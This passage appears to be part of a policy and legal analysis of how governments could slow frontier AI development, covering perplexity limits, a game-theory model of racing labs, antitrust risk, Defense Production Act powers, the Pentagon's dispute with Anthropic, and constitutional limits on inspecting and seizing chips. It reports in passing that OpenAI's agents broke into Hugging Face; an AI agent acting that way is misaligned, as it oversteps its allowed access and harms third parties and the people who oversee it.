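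The measure they suggest, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. A language model predicts text one piece at a time, giving a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity measures how uncertain these predictions are on average. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If that probability were one half, the perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

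MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training compute becomes looser whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train, but a perplexity floor would not, because it applies to the trained model's performance. However, a perplexity floor would be harder to check from outside. An inspector can estimate computing power from the number of chips, but to measure perplexity would have to run the model on text it had not seen before.

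Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. A company could therefore comply with the floor and keep making its model more dangerous. That seems a serious flaw in using perplexity as the only measure, though not in the idea of limits. The proposal also leaves open who would decide whether a company's safeguards were adequate, the question on which competitors are most likely to disagree.

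### President Trump's case against global rules

On 19 November, Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He said that AI had great potential but also harmful elements that needed careful management, so his objection was to global control rather than to control of any kind.

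Two arguments lie behind it. The first is about sovereignty. At a summit in India in February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). The second is about the race with China. "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead," Trump told executives on the day of the Accord. The argument is that common rules would slow the United States more than the countries behind it, and that an international body might give those countries a say over American companies.

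The sovereignty argument is strong against an organisation that could switch off American chips, but much weaker against a treaty under which Congress writes the law and American judges issue the warrants. The administration also accepts that one country may regulate computing in another, because its own November chip rule applies to data centres in Malaysia and Brazil. The argument about the lead depends on how long the lead would last, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to 12 months and MIRI put at about six.

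At the same meeting, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. His position is friendlier to an agreement but not much more detailed, since the Chinese account describes no specific mechanism.

### Why rivals may need a government

A company that slows down alone takes all the losses, while its competitors share the benefit. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this point in July in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, because "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, the game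 theory example in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two American developers, X and Y, must each decide whether to hold back their next model for a year of safety work or race ahead. The invented figures below are X's results in billions of dollars, minus its share of the expected cost of accidents. Y's figures are the same with the roles swapped.

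| What the companies do | X's result with no penalty | X's result with a penalty of 6 for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| X races, Y holds back | 14 | 8 |
| X holds back, Y races | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 4 | −2 |

Without a penalty, X does better by racing, whatever Y does. If Y holds back, X gets 14 instead of 10, and if Y races, X gets 4 instead of 1. Y reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 each, although both would prefer 10. Signing a joint promise does not change these payoffs.

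A penalty of 6 for racing makes holding back the better choice for X, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, X now gets 8 by racing and 10 by holding back. If the rival races, X gets −2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Any penalty above 4 would work if the government always caught violations. If it caught only half of them, the penalty would have to be above 8. The fine for obstructing a chemical inspection, $25,000 a day, comes to about $9 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of what X would gain without a penalty by racing against a rival that holds back.

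Defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly reply that companies meet the same rivals year after year. Suppose that X and Y each hold back as long as the other does, and race forever once the other cheats. X then gains 4 in the year it cheats and loses 6 in every later year. Cheating doesn't benefit X if it values each year's results at least 40% as much as the previous year's, so the promise could hold without government involvement. Embedded assessors help because Y can respond only to cheating it finds out about.

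The threat of losing future cooperation would mean little to a company that could win the contest by racing for one year. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and the first to automate this work might gain a lead that nobody could close. Voluntary promises are therefore most likely to break down when the danger is greatest.

Now suppose that a foreign developer, Z, races whatever X and Y do, and that its government does not penalise it. X and Y get only 2 each by holding back, because Z takes their customers and might cause the accident itself, but they get 3 each if they both race too. The American penalty can still make them hold back, because if only one of them raced, it would keep just 1 even if it earned 7 before the penalty. But the government would be forcing its companies to accept a total of 4 instead of 6, and it would be under pressure to remove the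 penalty. Only Z's own government can penalise Z, so a domestic law needs an international agreement to last.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, disputes part of this. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on. If this effect raised the result of holding back in the example from 2 to more than 3, the United States would gain by keeping its penalty even without an agreement. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

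The companies' record mostly fits the example. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Anthropic once promised in its policy to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that cites this decision and calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*).

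By June Anthropic was offering to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as the example predicts for a company that would prefer both companies to hold back but won't do so alone. The evidence is especially strong because Anthropic talks more about safety than most of its rivals and had made the promise publicly.

Companies sometimes hold back on their own. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But these pauses were short. Anthropic also voluntarily bars each new frontier model from helping with research on later models for 14 days, apart from safety work, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

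### When competitors agree to slow down

Two companies that tried to escape the dilemma by signing a contract might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are one of these kinds. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a joint pause as such an agreement, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

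A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that their case is different in kind because the risk of catastrophe falls mostly on people who are not their customers. Felstead thinks a court might be sympathetic, but that a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

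Felstead's analysis also shows that the risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses by itself under public pressure has made no agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses, are easier to defend than a formal pact, but they still let one company's failed test restrict another's output. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. Verification, notice to rivals and penalties for leaving would make a pause work, but they would also be the plaintiffs' best evidence of an agreement.

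Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, six days after the heads of the last three companies publicly supported Amodei's first essay. They claim that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. But they say the law forbids competitors "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

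The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and public statements of support on the same day seem like weak evidence of one. But the companies disagreed about the legal risk before anybody sued. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said there was no need to wait for one. Crowell & Moring thinks the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may also raise antitrust concerns. The usual ways to get reassurance, an advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a review by the Justice Department, often take months, according to Just Security.

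A government order largely removes the antitrust problem. As Felstead explains, a company that stops because a statute requires it has not conspired with anybody. A treaty with implementing legislation would therefore also protect companies from antitrust claims, as long as they did only what the law required. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, gives similar protection. Under section 707, anyone who complies with an order made under the act is not liable for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

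Section 708 of that Act offers a route that does not involve an order. It lets the president bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement, and gives them a defence if somebody sues. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, sets out the steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and may then consult the industry.
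2. Officials draw up rules for making agreements. The companies negotiate at meetings that a government official chairs and the Justice Department and the FTC attend, with a full transcript.
3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.
4. The agreement lasts for five years, and officials can renew it. They can also change or end it at any time, and the antitrust protection then ends for anything the companies do afterwards.

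The protection is narrower than immunity. A company has to prove that it acted within the agreement, and the defence is available only if the government actively supervised the arrangement. The White House has not presented the Accord as a section 708 agreement, so Trump's signature on it does not give the six companies this defence.

The government already uses this procedure. In April 2026 the Justice Department approved an updated agreement among nuclear fuel companies (Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary* (2026)). In June Trump invoked the Act so that munitions suppliers could discuss supply problems, or "essentially collude", as a senior Pentagon official put it (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026)). Section 708 also does not expire,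 whereas Congress has to keep extending most of the Act (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025)).

However, both of those agreements were meant to increase supply, and a pause would restrict it. The government would have to argue that slowing AI development helps provide for the national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly, and an attorney general who feared rogue AI agents could make that argument, but one who thought the lead over China mattered most would probably refuse.

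Section 708 also solves only part of the two-firm problem. It would let X and Y negotiate openly, share test results and agree when to stop, but it would neither make Y join nor fine X for leaving. Its defence covers federal antitrust law and similar state laws, so the companies could still face claims under European or Chinese competition law. It would suit a trial period for joint limits like those that Altman and Brockman proposed, followed by a statute if a company left.

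### Public opinion and political money

Whether Congress would pass such a statute depends partly on how much voters care. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and a smaller majority, 55%, thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Standard (2026)). The poll began only five days after Amodei's essay had put a slowdown in the news, and people who favour a slowdown in general may not support a treaty with China or foreign inspectors in American data centres.

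The Standard also reports that some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came in 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million. The donations show that people in the industry have a way to reach the president that the 55% lack. They are not proof that money bought the Accord, because Trump has also opposed regulation for other reasons, including competition with China.

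In June, however, Amodei promised that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its own legislative proposals, which include binding rules for testing frontier models. Brockman, the donor, later co-wrote the proposal for limits on AI's abilities. Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for more government involvement than the president was willing to provide.

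## What the United States can already order a chip owner to do

Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them, so a government carrying out an international agreement would sooner or later need to give orders to a chip owner who objects. It might order the owner to report its chips, admit inspectors, switch the chips off, move them to another site or surrender them. Current American law gives the president a fairly good basis for demanding reports, a weaker one for harsher orders, and almost none for seizing chips in peacetime.

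| Order | Closest existing power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report the chips | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Lapses on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| Admit inspectors | Section 705, or export licence conditions for chips abroad | Fourth Amendment, and no provision for foreign inspectors |
| Switch the chips off | Defense Production Act, section 101, or emergency economic powers | Untested for this purpose, or requires a foreign interest in the property |
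| Move the chips | Emergency economic powers | Requires a foreign interest in the property |
| Surrender the chips | Selective Service Act | Applies only to plants that refuse orders for military goods |

### Reports and inspections

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand records and reports from companies, inspect their premises and question their staff under oath, where this helps to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has long used it to survey defence suppliers. Newsroom America's coverage of the Act includes a November 2026 survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for the armed forces.

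In October 2023, President Joe Biden extended this power to AI with an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, the results of safety tests and any very large computing cluster. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in late January 2024 that the first reports were about to begin. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It covered training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s is more than 6,000 times lower, so the rule would have covered only a handful of the clusters that MIRI wants governments to register.

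Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the revocation also removed the order's identity checks on cloud customers. No company now has to report its chips under the Act.

A later president could require the reports again without asking Congress, and with little legal risk. The Biden reports make it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. However, the maximum penalty for refusing is a fine of $10,000 and a year in prison, and the fine would be trivial for a large company. Under the section, the president may disclose confidential information only after deciding that keeping it secret would harm national defence, and would probably have to decide this before giving a company's report to an international inspectorate.

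Section 705's reporting power is also temporary, and in the first week of December 2026 it was days from expiring. Most of the Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress extended it that November, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

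Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to modernise it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). But a monitoring regime that might have to last for decades should not depend on a law that Congress has recently extended for only months at a time.

### Can the same Act switch chips off?

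Section 101 contains much stronger powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government routinely makes companies fill defence orders before any others. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and it can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. Officials used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein calls these broader powers largely untested.

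Of the powers in the Defense Production Act, allocation is the one that could matter to a chip owner. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can forbid the use of particular facilities or divert them to another purpose. A president could try to use one to stop a training run by arguing that national defence, as the Act defines it, includes protecting critical infrastructure. A judge might take that argument seriously now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

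The owner would have good arguments against such an order. The regulations reserve allocation for cases in which the armed forces would otherwise go short of something, and nobody proposes halting a training run to free chips for the Pentagon. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. A court might accept a short order against one dangerous model, but it would be much less likely to accept a permanent cap on training under a law that Congress wrote to increase production.

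### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon came close to using these powers against an AI company. Anthropic's $200 million contract barred the use of the company's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

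On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until Friday to agree. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use Claude anyway. A senior official told Michigan Public (2026) that the Act would compel the company "if they want to or not". Two days after the meeting, Amodei publicly defended the restrictions, saying that as far as Anthropic knew they had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models (DW).

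In an analysis published the day after the meeting, Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms, and the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured it. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that looked like a demand for a new product. Commerce regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a judge in New York, applying a different law, had rejected the FBI's similar demand that Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. Rozenshtein also noted that the Pentagon was calling Anthropic both a supply chain risk and essential to national defence.

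The courts never had to decide, because the government carried out its other threat. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026)).

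Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and it got two different answers:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and again, in a final ruling, on 27 August. Lin found that the statute concerned sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties" on the company mainly for criticising it, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).
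- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product by training restrictions into it, even without a bad motive.

Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November and contractors had to obey it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

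Both rulings concern what the government buys, so they don't settle how far it can use the Act to order a company to act. They do show how much a government can do without such orders. A president could refuse federal contracts to data centre owners who reject inspection, but this would have little effect on an owner with no government business. If the policy applied equally to critics and supporters of the administration, it would avoid the retaliation that Lin found.

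The September ruling could also conflict with an agreement. If a treaty required developers to train certain refusals into their models, the Pentagon could treat those refusals as a supply-chain risk, and companies could lose military contracts for obeying the treaty. Congress could prevent this with an exemption.

Threats like Hegseth's may also cost the Act some of its support. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). The committee's unanimous vote seven weeks later suggests that the consensus survived.

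### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is better suited to stopping an activity than to requiring one. Once the president has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the government may block or prohibit the use, transfer or transportation of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have any interest. It can also require records and reports. A person who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years, far more than under the Defense Production Act.

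The Supreme Court narrowed this law on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. Six of the nine justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of vast importance.

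The ruling leaves the powers that matter here mostly intact. The word "regulate" was a vague basis for a tariff, but the same law expressly allows the president to prohibit the "use" of property. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, its contract is a foreign interest, so the president could probably order the data centre to end the run. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court also let a president use this law to carry out an international deal. It upheld orders that cancelled claims on frozen Iranian assets, as the United States had promised Iran in the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran.

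An emergency order would be hard to justify against an American company that trains a model for American customers on its own chips. The company's foreign shareholders or overseas users might count as a foreign interest, since officials have always read the phrase broadly. But that reasoning would give the president power over almost every large American company, and the justices who rejected the tariffs would probably be suspicious of it. The threat must also come substantially from abroad, but the Hugging Face break-in began in an American laboratory.

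The law also does not let the president restrict the exchange of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and an AI developer might argue that a model's answers deserve the same protection. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign persons, organisations or countries that took part, so no emergency order could confiscate an American company's chips.

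### What export law leaves out

Export controls, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, are the government's best-developed power over chips. An experienced agency administers them, the penalties are heavy, and owners have few opportunities to challenge a rule in court. The Commerce Department's licences could require buyers to report on training runs and admit inspectors.

The Act does not cover a chip that a company buys in California and installs in Virginia. It does let Commerce restrict what Americans themselves do, but only for a short list of purposes, such as nuclear weapons and missiles, that does not include training a commercial model. Washington can therefore impose tighter conditions on an Nvidia chip in Malaysia than on the same chip in Texas. This makes sense as policy towards China but is backwards for a treaty, since other countries would mainly want assurance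 about chips on American soil.

### Why the president cannot simply seize a data centre

In 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike across the country. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run out of weapons, so he ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes and had decided against it.

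Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. He argued that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A ratified treaty does not necessarily strengthen the president's position. In *Medellín* the Supreme Court put George W. Bush's memorandum in Jackson's weakest category, and it could do the same with an order to surrender chips under an AI treaty that Congress had not implemented.

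The original Defense Production Act would have helped most, because it let the president requisition equipment and materials for national defence in return for compensation, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for military goods. Training a forbidden model does not involve refusing such an order, so this power would not apply.

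An illegal seizure might still achieve something before a court ended it. Truman held the steel mills for almost eight weeks in 1952, which might be long enough to stop a model that was attacking the electricity grid. The three dissenting justices in that case thought a president could act in an emergency until Congress made a decision. But no other government would rely on such seizures to enforce a treaty.

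### Inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

Congress can give the government these missing powers, but the Constitution limits how officials use them. Three Supreme Court decisions on the Fourth Amendment set most of the rules for inspecting businesses.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a federal workplace safety law that let inspectors enter businesses without a warrant. Bill Barlow, who owned an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, had turned away an inspector who didn't have one. The Court also held that the government can get a warrant without suspecting a particular firm of anything, as long as it shows that it chose the firm under a general and neutral plan. The chemical weapons law uses this kind of warrant.

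*New York v. Burger* (1987) created a wider exception. Police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court allowed the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" business, whose owners expect inspections. For such inspections, the Court required a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute that limits the time, place and scope of inspections. It had already accepted warrantless inspections of mines in 1981, under a law that requires inspections of every underground mine at least four times a year. If a mine owner refuses entry, inspectors seek a court order instead of forcing their way in.

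The Court has since treated the exception as narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotel keeper who refused could go to jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five of the nine justices struck the rule down because the owner had no chance to ask a neutral official to review the demand first. They said the Court had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, although governments have regulated them for centuries.

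Data centres are unlikely to qualify today. They have no special licence and no history of government inspections, and an owner who bought 64 H100s for a university laboratory had no reason to expect inspectors. If Congress created a licensing system with regular inspections, the argument for including data centres would grow stronger as owners got used to it, though a court could still refuse to add them to the four industries already covered.

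The sensors in MIRI's draft would record for years, but an administrative warrant normally allows officials to visit once and look at certain things. Attaching a government sensor to somebody's servers is probably a search, since the Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car was one. A judge might hesitate to grant a warrant with no end date.

A licence would be a safer basis for inspection. If a company needs a licence to run a large cluster, and the licence requires it to accept sensors and inspectors, the company has consented in advance. The government would still need a warrant procedure for owners of small clusters and people suspected of hiding chips, and the strictest procedure for searching a private home.

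### When an order becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The government must almost always pay an owner whose property it acquires or physically occupies, however small the loss, but it usually owes nothing if it only restricts how the owner may use the property.

*Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) provides the test for most restrictions. The city had declared Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top. The Court considered the economic impact on the owner, how far the restriction interfered with the owner's reasonable expectations for its investment, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, since the owner could still run the station at a reasonable return.

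In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes possession of movable goods, just as it must for land. To keep prices up, a federal programme had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The Court held that this was a taking even though the growers kept a right to any money left over after the government disposed of the raisins. Chips are movable goods, so the government would have to pay for any it confiscated.

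#### Monitoring in place

A rule limiting what chips may compute restricts their use, so the *Penn Central* test would normally apply. Developers would argue that they spent billions expecting to train better models. The government would answer that they could still run and sell their existing models, that the rule protects the public from a catastrophe, and that nobody could reasonably expect AI to stay unregulated. The government would probably win. In a 1992 case about beachfront land, the Supreme Court remarked that owners of movable goods should know that new regulation might make them worthless.

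A wartime case supports the same conclusion for an order to switch chips off. In 1942 the government closed most American gold mines to free workers and equipment for more useful mining. The owners claimed compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had never taken possession of the mines. By contrast, the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had seized and run during the war to prevent a strike.

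Whether a monitoring requirement counts as a taking could depend on who owns the equipment. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court held that a New York law requiring a landlord to let a company fix cables and two small boxes to her roof was a taking, because the occupation was permanent. A government sensor bolted into a server room would raise the same issue, but the Court suggested that the result might be different if the landlord had owned the equipment. Congress could therefore require data centre owners to buy and own approved sensors, as many businesses already do with safety equipment.

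The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about a pesticide maker's test data, that trade secrets are property too. Disclosing them could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality, but not if the company had handed over the data knowing that officials might disclose it. If an inspector copied a developer's training code and leaked it, the leak could cost the government more than all the sensors.

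#### Forced relocation

MIRI's draft would force owners of small clusters to move their chips, and this requirement is harder to classify. The government could compare it to a rule that people must keep explosives in a licensed store, which restricts where property is kept without changing who owns it. The owner could compare it to *Horne*, where the Supreme Court found a taking even though the growers kept an interest in the raisins.

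Whether an order to move chips counts as regulation or a taking would probably depend on its details. If the owner can choose between several private facilities, keep control of the work on the chips and sell them later, the order looks more like regulation. If the government sends the chips to a site it runs and may refuse to return them, the order looks like a taking. A hospital that keeps chips on its premises to protect patients' data would have the strongest claim, because it might lose the only use it bought them for.

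#### A permanent foreign inspector

California once allowed union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a physical taking, even though the organisers were not there all the time. It reasoned that the right to keep people out was part of the farmers' property, and that the state had given some of that right to the organisers. By that logic, stationing an inspector in a data centre every working day would clearly be a taking, whatever the inspector's nationality.

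But the Court made an exception for health and safety inspections. The government may make access a condition of a licence or permit if the condition is related to the activity's risks and roughly proportionate to them. The resident inspectors at nuclear power plants fit this exception easily. A Chinese inspector in a Texas data centre could also fit it, if a federal licence required one and Congress explained that American inspectors alone would not do because China will accept limits on its own companies only if its inspectors can check American ones. No court has considered whether a foreign government's trust counts as a safety reason, so this is the least certain of the three answers.

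### What compensation might cost

An H100 cost about $31,250 in 2025, when 16 cost about $500,000. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which is a rough guide to the world total. In its 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, about three quarters of the computing power was in the United States. If the same share of the chips is there, the country has about 15 million.

| What the government does | Assumption | Cost |
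|---|---|---|
| Buys every chip at the 2025 price of an H100 | $31,250 each | $473 billion |
| Buys every chip after prices have halved | $15,625 each | $237 billion |
| Buys only the chips in small clusters | One chip in 20, at the 2025 price | $24 billion |
| Monitors every chip where it is | One idle week, then 2% of capacity lost over a four-year life | $12 billion |

These figures are only good enough to compare the options. The count includes chips that sell for much more than an H100 and others that sell for less, and it leaves out servers, networks and buildings. The share of chips in small clusters and the capacity that monitoring would use are guesses. For a university with 64 H100s, buying the chips would cost $2 million and monitoring them about $50,000. Even if the guess for monitoring is five times too low, monitoring would cost about an eighth as much as buying the chips at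 2025 prices.

The government could owe chip owners less than they lose. It must pay market value for what it takes, but generally not lost profits. It would owe little for monitoring chips where they are if the owners owned the sensors and a licence covered the inspectors, because the lost computing capacity would count as the effect of a regulation. Congress might still choose to pay, since owners who expect to lose money have a reason to hide their chips. But the government can't lower the price of buying the chips by first announcing a ban that makes them worthless, because courts disregard changes in value that the government's own project has caused.

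The cost to owners would be high if monitoring failed and they had to switch their chips off. If the whole American stock were off for a year, owners would lose a quarter of the chips' four-year life, worth about $118 billion at 2025 prices. The gold mine decision suggests that they might have no right to compensation, which their senators would find hard to accept.

### What an act of Congress would have to contain

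The president could start without Congress by ordering reports, adding inspection terms to export licences and refusing to buy from owners who reject them. The Trump administration shows no sign of wanting to go further. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), the president's executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier AI forbids anyone to read it as authority for compulsory licences or approval before release. A full monitoring regime needs a statute, with at least the following provisions:

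1. A duty to register chips above a threshold, whoever owns them and whether or not a foreigner has any interest in them. The statute should state this expressly, to satisfy the major questions doctrine, and let an agency move the threshold within limits that Congress sets.
2. A licence for every data centre above the threshold, with sensors and resident inspectors as conditions. The statute should fix the inspectors' hours and what they may look at, because *Burger* requires it, and should say why foreign inspectors are necessary.
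3. A fast warrant procedure for owners who have no licence or refuse entry, like the one in the chemical weapons law.
4. An express power to switch chips off, with a hearing within days and payment when the fault is the inspectors'.
5. A choice of private facilities for owners who have to move their chips, with the government paying for the move.
6. A power to buy chips compulsorily, with money to pay for them and a valuation date before the agreement became public.
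7. Penalties in proportion to the training run. Export law offers a model, since its civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction.
8. Permission to share owners' reports with the inspectorate, compensation for leaked secrets, and protection from supply-chain bans for companies that are only following the agreement.

The statute would also have to make an American official responsible for turning the inspectorate's decisions into duties for chip owners. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington refused an environmental group's request to enforce a decision by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol against the Environmental Protection Agency. The decision concerned how much of the pesticide methyl bromide each country could use. The court treated it as an international political commitment, and doubted whether Congress could let a foreign body make American law at all. On the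 court's reasoning, if the inspectorate lowered MIRI's threshold to eight chips, the owner of 12 chips in Ohio would have no new duty until an American agency adopted the change. The statute should therefore require the agency to decide on such changes within a fixed number of days.

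## What China, the European Union and host states can order, and foreign-owned chips

The United States would need a new statute to make chip owners accept full monitoring. Within days, China could probably make an owner report its chips, admit inspectors, or switch off, move or surrender the chips. The European Union (EU) has detailed rules for AI developers but hardly any for chip owners.

### Chinese law on services and on property

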